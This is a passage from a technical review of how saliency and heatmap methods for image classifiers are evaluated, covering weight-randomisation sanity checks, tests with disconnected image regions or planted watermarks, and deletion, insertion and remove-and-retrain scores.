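Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the original code that had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug corrected, guided backpropagation is insensitive to the later layers but not to the whole network. This is still a serious problem because the last layer determines which class gets the highest score.

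### Why guided backpropagation returns the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with random weights and three layers: the pixels, one convolutional layer with a ReLU, and a dense layer that computes the class scores. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class the user picks, while the gradient and DeconvNet give random noise.

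A patch of two pixels is enough to see why. Let the patch be *y* = (1, 0) and let the filters be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with a weight of 1 to the class score and once with a weight of −1. The first two filters respond to the patch, and the ReLU switches the other two off. Each method adds up a different selection of filters:

| | Filters included | Weights to the class score | Sum |
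|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 1 and −1 | (0, 0) |
| DeconvNet without pooling | All four | 1 only | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 1 only | (2, 0) |

The guided sum is a multiple of the patch. In a real random network, the other two sums don't cancel exactly, and scaling what is left to full brightness gives noise. For filters whose weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *c*, the average that guided backpropagation relies on is

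$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w^{T}y>0)\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}.$$

The filters that respond to a patch point towards it on average, so adding them up restores its pattern.

The number of filters this requires depends on their size. Nie and colleagues calculate that, for 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, at most about a thousand are needed to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, guided backpropagation gave a better picture on a convolutional network with 64 filters than on a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units. The small filters of convolutional networks are therefore part of the reason these pictures look so good.

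Adding max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave like guided backpropagation. A pooling step picks the largest value in each block, which is usually positive, so its switches mostly point to filters that responded to the image and carry nearly the same information as the ReLU mask that DeconvNet leaves out. The match is imperfect because a block can contain several positive values or none, and this may explain the odd texture in DeconvNet pictures. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to their random network, DeconvNet's output changed from noise to a recognisable cat. In a random VGG-16, both methods reproduced the fine detail of the photograph.

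The theorems apply only to random weights, and Nie and colleagues give a looser argument for trained networks. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so uniform areas disappear from the picture, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. In the first dense layer of VGG-16, the incoming weights of two randomly chosen units had almost the same distribution. Nie and colleagues infer that every unit in this layer passes back nearly the same picture, so the choice of class makes little difference to the combined picture.

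Their experiments support this. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture for a fully trained VGG-16 as for one with random dense layers. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly until the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two maps hardly changed.

### Rules that keep only positive contributions

Some versions of relevance propagation fail for a related reason. The αβ-rule can give negative contributions a weight of zero, so that only positive relevance reaches the pixels. Deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, two other methods, use the same rule. Each step back through a layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose every layer has the matrix

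$$Z=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and that the relevance starts as (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog".

| | "Cat" | "Dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| After one layer | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.80 |
| After two layers | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.98 |
| After three layers | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |

After three layers the two classes have almost the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches the form $c\gamma^T$. Multiplying this by any starting vector *v* gives $c(\gamma^T v)$, which is the same vector *c* times a number. Only that number still depends on the class, and scaling the heatmap to its own maximum removes it.

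To measure this, they sent pairs of random relevance vectors backwards through real networks and recorded how similar the vectors in each pair became. Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and most versions of relevance propagation reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. With the positive-only rule, the similarity exceeded 0.999999 on a network of only six layers. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

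In Sixt and colleagues' comparison, the only modified backward rules that passed were DeepLIFT and the version of relevance propagation that equals gradient times input. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions affect each other on the way back. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT's maps converged too. Their theorem does not cover guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, because the backward ReLU is not a matrix multiplication. For those two, they cite Nie and colleagues' analysis.

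One popular compromise uses the plain relevance rule in the dense layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutions. On VGG-16, randomising the weights changed the resulting maps, but mostly whole regions became brighter or dimmer while the detail inside them stayed the same. The compromise did not solve the problem on ResNet-50.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps as showing the input information the network used, rather than a score for each pixel. Even if this is right, a map that is the same for every class can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

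### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the standard datasets make the test unfair. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network may respond to it, and a trained network should too. The two heatmaps then agree even if the saliency method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs, which often have a single object in the middle, may have the same problem.

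They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use only part of the image. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the first of two groups of classes. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on this task. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation marked only the espresso. For a random network, and for one not trained on this task, the two methods marked both halves. Tasks with cut-off digits and with digits next to simple shapes gave similar results.

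These pictures, which Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye, show that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld replaced or retrained the whole network, not just its top layers. Nie and colleagues had already found that trained convolutional layers filter the image, so we would expect the maps to change here. The new tasks therefore don't contradict the finding that the maps are insensitive to the last layers, but they do undermine any general ranking of methods based on a single dataset.

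### The similarity measure and the order of layers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did worse than the gradient in the randomisation test, but much better than the gradient in a test that blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the prediction. They looked for an explanation in the randomisation test itself.

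Part of the problem is that SSIM favours noisy heatmaps. Its formula includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1, a covariance of 0.5 gives a value of about 0.5, while two unrelated patches of noise give about 0. A "method" that draws random dots would therefore get the best possible result. Raw gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so some of their good results may come from the noise and not from any sensitivity to the weights.

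The other problem is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Binder and colleagues give three reasons:

- If the early layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whether trained or random. A faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases.
- In networks such as ResNets, skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. When they randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so the heatmap should remain similar too.
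- Channels with strong activations tend to dominate a random layer as they dominated the trained one. Take two equally large groups of channels, one ten times as active as the other. By their formula, if the strong group's total contribution to a unit is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it with a probability of only about 3%.

These are good reasons to expect some resemblance after randomisation, but a map should still change when the last layer is random and the class scores have changed completely. Binder and colleagues accept that if changing the weights alters the network's predictions, it should also alter the explanation. They recommend using the test to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

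More recent results also depend on which similarity measure is used. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer, the rank correlation between a built-in heatmap and its randomised version was negative, and the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, but cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16. For the paper's own relevance method, only SSIM showed a change, with values of about 0.45 to 0.56.

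### Revised tests

The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists several variants of the test. Some randomise the whole network at once, one layer at a time, or from the bottom up. A 2024 revision by Hedström and colleagues averages the results over noisy copies of the image. Binder and colleagues think that starting at the bottom could be more informative, because it removes the strong activations that otherwise carry over. They also suggest comparing maps only at pixels to which the early layers respond, and excluding the part that passes through skip connections. They admit that such corrections are hard to define in general and may have to differ between architectures.

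*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations instead of the heatmaps. It treats a backward pass as a set of weighted paths from the class score to the pixels and measures the distance between two such sets, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. This distance rose sharply as soon as the first layer was randomised, even for methods whose heatmaps kept much of their structure. For example, the heatmap from one version of relevance propagation on VGG-16 still had a rank correlation of 0.341 with the original after full randomisation. So the calculation can depend on the weights even when the heatmap largely does not. This helps to locate the fault but is of little use to someone who sees only the heatmap, and the paper agrees that the heatmaps still fail the test.

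### Class activation maps with random weights

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied the top-down test to several class activation methods, using 60 scans, five sets of random weights and a network that classifies brain tumours. The table gives the average rank correlation between the original map and the map after randomisation, ignoring its sign.

| | Only the classifier layer random | Random down to a middle block | Random down to an early block |
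|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |

The first column is the most informative because its results varied little between the five sets of weights, with a standard deviation of at most 0.028. In the other two columns, the variation is often larger than the differences between methods. When signs are ignored, even unrelated maps have an average correlation above zero, so a correlation of 0.3 doesn't mean that a third of the map is left. This may also be why most methods level off near 0.3.

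Eigen-CAM's correlation is 1.000 because it doesn't use the class scores. LayerCAM's 0.920 is more surprising, since LayerCAM uses the gradient of the class score. A likely reason is that it sets negative gradients to zero. Suppose three channels have activations of 4, 3 and 5 at one position and 1, 0 and 2 at another. With any positive weights, the first position comes out brighter. Weights of 1, −2 and 0 would give the two positions values of −2 and 1, which reverses the order. Grad-CAM++ also drops negative gradients, and it has the next-highest correlation. As with the positive-only relevance rule, dropping the negative terms removes much of what distinguishes one class from another.

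XGrad-CAM's figure may not apply to other networks. The method was derived for ReLU networks, but the network tested here uses a different activation function, so the sum of activations in the formula's denominator can be close to zero.

The brightest point of LayerCAM's map fell on the tumour in 30.7% of scans, compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM. But LayerCAM's map hardly changes when the classifier layer is randomised, so this accuracy is weak evidence that the map explains the network's decision. The map could still be useful to someone who only wants to find the tumour.

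*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, found a similar value for Grad-CAM on 40 images from four apple classes. Randomising the classifier layer gave a rank correlation of 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.32 only when several blocks of convolutions were randomised too. In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, SmoothGrad maps changed substantially after training on shuffled labels, so a method that passes one version of the test on one network may not pass with another version or network.

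### Why a pass is necessary but not sufficient

The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the weights a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. The class scores depend on the weights, so if new weights change which parts of the image the scores depend on, a faithful map must change too. A single unchanged map is not enough to reject a method, because the trained and random networks may both respond to the only object in the picture. The evidence is much stronger if randomising the weights changes the predictions but leaves the maps unchanged for many images and classes.

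A change in the map when the weights are randomised is not enough to show that the map is correct. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and print the numbers as a heatmap. Each new set of weights would produce a different picture, but none would contain any information about the image.

Methods in real use can also pass this test and still mislead. Grad-CAM's maps change when the classifier layer is randomised, but in the earlier dense-layer example, Grad-CAM gave two cells the same brightness even though the layer ignored one of them. The test can't detect this error because it compares two heatmaps with each other, not with what the network can use.

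## Does the map stay off what the network cannot use?

Ordinary photographs provide no ground truth for a heatmap, but researchers can create some by cutting the network's connections between part of the image and the class score. Changing the pixels in that part then has no effect on the score, so any heat there is an error.

A weaker kind of test leaves the network's connections in place and controls the training data, for example by making a watermark the only clue to the label. The rest of the image then doesn't help the network predict the label, but it may still affect the output, so a map that highlights areas outside the watermark is less clearly wrong.

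### A theorem about an unseen half

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) begins with a network small enough to analyse. One convolutional layer with *V* filters and a ReLU produces feature maps of *h* × *w* values. Max-pooling shrinks them to *h′* × *w′*, and a single dense layer computes the class score. The dense layer's weights are set to zero for the lower half of the pooled maps, so the score does not depend on the lower half of the image, apart from a narrow strip at the boundary. The filters and the remaining weights have random values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, as they might before training.

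Let *m* be the patch of pixels under the filter at position (*i*, *j*), and let ‖*m*‖ be the square root of the sum of its squared values. If there are more than 20 filters, the Grad-CAM value at that position, averaged over the random weights, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\|m\|.$$

The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black, and it doesn't depend on which half the patch is in. On average, Grad-CAM therefore highlights image content everywhere, even where the network cannot use it.

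The cause is Grad-CAM's single weight per channel. The zero gradients in the hidden half make this average smaller but not zero, and it then applies to the entire feature map. With random weights, the sum over channels is equally likely to be positive or negative at any active position. The ReLU replaces the negative sums with zero and keeps the positive ones, so the mean is above zero. (The limit of 20 filters comes from the way the proof bounds this mean. The same reasoning gives a positive mean even for one filter.)

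The theorem covers only untrained networks, and any given position is dark in half of them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, but a trained network is a better test.

### A trained network with a dead zone

Taimeskhanov and colleagues removed the last max-pooling step from a VGG-16, which left final feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. They then set all the weights between the bottom nine rows of these maps and the first dense layer to zero and kept them there. The five rows above still respond to pixels well below them, because their receptive fields are large. Only the bottom 54 rows of pixels (24% of the image), called the dead zone, have no path to the class scores.

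Masking the network lowered its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet from 90.4% to 87.0% and its top-1 accuracy from 71.5% to 66.5%. The loss is small, probably because objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 test images. Each image shows one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the dead zone. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal on top of another, which avoids the seam.

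Their measure divides the size of the heatmap in the dead zone by the size of the whole heatmap, where "size" means the square root of the sum of squared values. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a completely even map scores 49, although only 24% of its heat is in the dead zone.

| | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
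| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

All the methods with one weight per channel put heat in the dead zone. Opti-CAM, which searches for the channel weights that give the masked image the highest class score, did worse than Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a uniform map would. The order of the methods in the middle of the table means little, since a single method's scores typically varied by about 10 points between images.

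HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which is zero in the bottom nine rows. Its maps were blank over 61% of the image, including 37% that can affect the network's output through the receptive fields of the upper rows. A completely blank heatmap would also score zero, so the measure detects heat where there should be none, but doesn't detect when heat is missing.

Putting the same animal in both places makes the test hard, because the channels that detect the visible animal also respond to the hidden one. Few real networks leave nine rows of their last feature maps unused, but a dense layer with very uneven weights would cause a milder version of the same error.

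The architecture is a more important limit. A network with global average pooling and one linear layer weights all the cells of a channel equally, so it can't ignore the lower half as a network with a dense layer on the full map can. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the single linear layer in their theorem as the dominant design since ResNet, but in a ResNet this layer receives the mean of each channel, not the full map. They leave an extension to ResNet-like networks for future work.

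### Grids of disconnected photographs

Average pooling doesn't prevent the error if it covers only part of the map. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows this with 2 × 2 grids of photographs. In the grid pointing game, an existing test, the four photographs belong to different classes, and the network classifies each one on its own with a confidence of at least 0.99. The score is the share of positive heat that falls on the photograph of the chosen class, so an even map scores 0.25.

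Heat on another photograph isn't necessarily wrong in this game, because the network processes the whole grid. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, fur in one can raise the score for the breed in the other.

Rao and colleagues' stricter version, DiFull, makes this impossible. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, which averages only over that photograph's part of the feature maps. The top-left and bottom-right photographs belong to the same class, so a method that marks everything resembling the class will mark both, although only one can affect the score.

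Grad-CAM should fail here for the same reason as in the earlier dense-layer example. It averages the gradients, so it gives a channel the same weight in both photographs. LayerCAM doesn't average them, so it should mark only the photograph the network can use.

The experiments with VGG-11 and ResNet-18, using 2,000 heatmaps per method, matched this pattern. At the last layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class, and only LayerCAM did not. The gradient, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were almost perfect at every layer. The little heat they put elsewhere came from stretching the maps of later layers to image size.

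Guided backpropagation does well on DiFull even though its maps barely change when a network's later layers are randomised. A backward signal can travel only along existing connections, whatever their weights, so it can't reach a photograph that isn't connected to the output. Passing DiFull is therefore weak evidence that a backward method responds to what the network has learned.

Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph can't change the score. It did slightly worse on later, smaller maps, where the covering square more often overlaps two photographs. RISE did badly. It hides random parts of the image and gives each pixel credit for the scores obtained while it was visible, so a pixel in a disconnected photograph gets credit whenever it is visible together with the important ones. With 1,000 random masks, RISE located the right photograph well for about half the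 grids and gave noisy maps for the rest.

DiFull can't show whether the heat within the right photograph is in the right place, and real networks don't have a separate head for each quarter of the image. A more natural variant, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but lets receptive fields cross the borders between photographs. DiPart gave very similar results.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

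Rao and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM usually has an easier task than gradient methods, because it explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer. They therefore applied every method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer.

Comparing the methods at the same layer changes their ranking in the grid pointing game, which leaves the photographs connected. At the pixels, the gradient methods' positive heat was almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM, which did badly at early layers. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from the layer where it is applied rather than from how it weights the channels. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version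 of the paper, also finds that the differences between some methods essentially vanish at the same layer.

Part of this agreement follows from ResNet-18's architecture. At the last layer, gradient times input is HiResCAM without the final ReLU, and HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map.

Gradient methods can also make up much of the difference without moving to a later layer. On VGG-11, the pixel-level map of Integrated Gradients located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM at the last layer once it was blurred with a filter 257 pixels wide. The whole grid is only 448 pixels wide, so this blur removes the fine detail that is the main reason for working at the pixels. On DiFull, the blur made the results slightly worse because it spreads heat across the borders between photographs.

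Blurring gradient times input helped on VGG-11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values in a network around zero and so changes the signs of many contributions. They tested a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, and blurring did not help there either.

### Evidence planted in the training data

In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluation of Feature Attribution Methods in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rattenberry (2022) randomly labelled half of a set of chest X-rays "positive", whatever the patient's diagnosis, and added a watermark of random size and position to only those images. Without using the watermark, no network could be right more than half the time on new images. A ResNet-34 reached 97.5% accuracy and a VGG-16 reached 100%, so both must have relied on the watermark.

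Rattenberry kept the pixels above a brightness threshold and divided the area they shared with the watermark's rectangle by the total area covered by either. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows the average over ten thresholds. FullGrad combines the gradient at the pixels with contributions from the biases in every layer.

| | ResNet-34 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.189 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.203 | 0.077 |
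| LayerCAM | 0.203 | 0.151 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.224 | 0.132 |
| FullGrad | 0.276 | 0.403 |

FullGrad did best on both networks, but each experiment used only ten images. The measure also penalises coarse maps, because a large blob spreads beyond a small watermark. On the VGG-16, Grad-CAM's maps were empty, perhaps because the weighted sum was negative everywhere and the ReLU set it to zero. The other class activation methods put much of their heat to the right of the watermark, near the edge of the chest.

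In another run, a ResNet-34 with an accuracy of 98.5% had class activation maps that highlighted the border between the spine and the lung and barely overlapped the watermark. FullGrad's overlap never exceeded 0.07. The class activation maps' low overlap is surprising because Grad-CAM divides a ResNet's score correctly among the cells of the last layer, apart from the ReLU. Those cells may have detected the watermark from a distance, through their large receptive fields, or they may add a similar amount to the score in every image, with or without a watermark. In either case, the map could show each cell's contribution correctly and still mislead a reader about which pixels the network used.

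Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs, varying whether a watermark was informative. In the first version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark. In the second, half of each did, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark. The probability that they ranked a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

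The heatmaps barely reflected this. Clark and colleagues tested deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, two versions of relevance propagation and Gradient SHAP, which is related to Integrated Gradients but averages over several baselines. When a test image had a watermark, the watermark's pixels received about twice the average heat, regardless of how the network had been trained. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether it had been informative in training (the first version against the second) explained only 2% to 3%.

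Some of the heat depends on how the image is stored. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour scale, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and retrained the networks on the same pictures and task. With Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation, the bright watermark then received less heat than the same area without it. Deconvolution still marked the watermark strongly, which suggests that it responds more to edges than to brightness.

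These results are strong evidence that heat on a watermark doesn't prove the network learned it as a clue. They are weaker evidence that the heat is unfaithful, because the watermark did influence the output of networks trained without watermarks. Those networks also did worse on images where watermarks appeared mostly on dogs (0.85, compared with 0.90 on clean images). Clark and colleagues also ignored whether heatmap values were positive or negative, and didn't test any class activation method.

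### Uninformative pixels that the network uses

A pixel can be useful to the network even if it carries no information about the label. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested sixteen methods on images in which the class depends only on T- and L-shaped figures, set against white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. In smoothed noise, a pixel beside the figure resembles the noise on top of the figure, so a network can use that pixel to subtract the noise. The filter [1, −1] in an earlier example did the same with two inputs.

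*XAI-TRIS* counts heat on such a pixel as an error because the pixel has no statistical connection to the label. But the network's output does depend on the pixel, so a faithful heatmap should mark it. The benchmark therefore measures whether a method finds the class's features. Someone looking for signs of disease may care more about those features than about the network's computation. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same benchmark, as well as brain scans containing artificial lesions.

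A background of smoothed noise made most methods' results worse. In two of the four tasks, an edge filter that doesn't use the network did better with this background than nearly every method. Results also differed greatly between network types that solved the task about equally well, and no method was best throughout.

Domeniconi and colleagues hide coloured shapes in crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and use the same mix of backgrounds for every class. Because their networks had about 99% accuracy, the researchers treat the shape's pixels as the correct heatmap. This is reasonable, but high accuracy doesn't rule out some use of the background.

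In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) avoid this assumption by measuring the effect on the network directly. They remove one part of an artificial black-and-white bird, such as its wings, and record how much the output changes. One of their scores compares the heat on important pixels with the heat at random positions, and a score of 0.5 is chance level. On a ResNet-50, the plain gradient scored 0.500 and Integrated Gradients 0.510. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for images with some regions hidden, scored 0.932.

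But the ranking depends on the score. On a measure of how closely the amounts of heat match, LIME got 0.293 and the gradient 0.378. LIME divides the image into regions that separate the bird from the background, which helps it find the bird but not the parts of it that matter most. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues didn't test any class activation method.

### Where the rule breaks

In any architecture, gradient methods, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation don't highlight pixels that are disconnected from the output, because their signals follow the network's connections. Occlusion doesn't either, except that its map can spill past the connected pixels by up to the width of the occluding square.

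Class activation methods that use one weight per channel can highlight areas the network cannot use when later layers treat positions differently. This happens when a dense layer follows unpooled maps, when pooling covers only part of a map, and often when the method is applied to earlier layers, including those of a ResNet. HiResCAM and LayerCAM avoid the problem in the individual cells of the map, but stretching the map to the size of the image can still spread heat onto pixels that the network ignores.

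In a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, every cell of the last convolutional layer affects the class score, but a whole channel has no effect if its weight for that class is zero. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Ablation-CAM leave such a channel out of the map. Score-CAM still includes it, and Eigen-CAM can even make it the brightest part.

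## Does the score change when the highlighted pixels are removed?

Removal tests take away the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls. They work with any trained classifier and any photograph, whereas tests with known answers need an altered network or planted evidence.

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed an early version of this test for colour images. The test disturbs one region after another in the order the heatmap gives. They wanted a measurement because a heatmap can look sensible but be useless. For example, a heatmap that covers the whole of a handwritten 3 doesn't show what distinguishes it from an 8. On three large collections of photographs, relevance propagation did better than the gradient and DeconvNet. All five researchers had helped to develop relevance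 propagation, so a test by others would carry more weight.

### Deletion and insertion

The scores that most later papers use come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. Rank the pixels from hottest to coolest. Let $x_{-t}$ be the image without its hottest fraction *t*, let $x_{+t}$ be an image that contains only that fraction, and let $p_c$ be the probability of class *c*. Then

$$\text{deletion}=\int_0^1 p_c(x_{-t})\,dt,\qquad \text{insertion}=\int_0^1 p_c(x_{+t})\,dt.$$

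Each score is the area under a curve. A good heatmap has a low deletion score, because the probability collapses early, and a high insertion score, because it recovers early. Suppose a deletion curve has these five points:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the class | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Straight lines between the points divide the area into four strips. Each is 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two ends, so the score is

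$$0.25\,(0.65+0.30+0.15+0.05)=0.2875.$$

If another heatmap for the same photograph gave 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, it would have a worse score, 0.5375. In the first curve, more than half of the area lies in the first strip, so the hottest pixels largely determine the score. Only the order of the pixels matters, so a heatmap that gives its top two pixels 1 and 0.99 scores the same as one that gives them 1 and 0.01.

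"Removing" a pixel means replacing it with something else. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour rather than a blur, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, because the classifier might label an oval patch on a plain canvas as a balloon.

The deletion and insertion scores also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid size of a single heatmap method on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that sharper maps had better deletion scores, while more spread-out maps had better insertion scores. The paper prefers deletion, which starts from the real image, to insertion, which starts from an arbitrary one.

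### Average drop and increase in confidence

Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the heatmap as a mask in their tests of Grad-CAM++. They multiplied each photograph by its heatmap, so that hot pixels kept their brightness and cold ones went dark, and ran the result through the network. Let $y_i$ be the class score for the full image *i* and $o_i$ the score for the masked one. Over *N* images,

$$\text{average drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,y_i-o_i)}{y_i},\qquad \text{increase in confidence}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1(o_i>y_i).$$

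A low average drop and a high increase in confidence are good. If the scores for three images go from 0.8 to 0.6, from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.9 to 0.45, the individual drops are 25%, 0% and 50%. The average drop is 25%, and confidence increased for one image in three. The second image's rise counts as a 0% drop, so it doesn't offset the falls in the others.

In one of Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests, the average drop was 46.6% for Grad-CAM and 36.8% for Grad-CAM++. In another, the drops were 28.5% and 19.5%, respectively. They concluded that the weights of Grad-CAM++ suit the model better, but a map can also have a lower average drop simply because it covers more of the image.

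### Retraining after removal

A network trained on ordinary photographs has not been trained on images with large grey holes. If its score falls when pixels are replaced with grey, those pixels may have been important, or the image may just be too different from the training photographs to classify.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs with the same proportion of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the remaining 10% of the pixels, and the original network had failed mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

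Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the hottest pixels, from 10% to 90% of the total, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The better the heatmap method, the further accuracy should fall.

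Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the useless inputs first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

They then tested 18 heatmap methods on ImageNet, on photographs of food and on photographs of birds, training five networks for each setting. For comparison, they also removed pixels at random and according to a simple edge filter. The gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than the random ranking, on every dataset and at every level of removal. These three methods also did no better than the edge filter, and they differed little from each other. With 90% of the pixels removed,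 the best and worst of the three differed by 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

SmoothGrad didn't help, although it takes 15 times as many gradient computations in this setup. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients. If a pixel's gradient is 3 in one copy and −3 in another, SmoothGrad gives it 0 and squaring first gives it 9. Squaring a single gradient map helped only a little, and Hooker and colleagues leave open why squaring and averaging work so well together.

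ROAR tests whether a heatmap highlights information that a new network can't get elsewhere in the image, which may differ from the information the original network used. If the original network recognised boats by the water around them, a new one trained without the water can learn to recognise the hull instead. Accuracy then barely falls, so a heatmap that correctly highlighted the water scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks are different and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a feature is gone. They expect such cases to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy at some level of removal.

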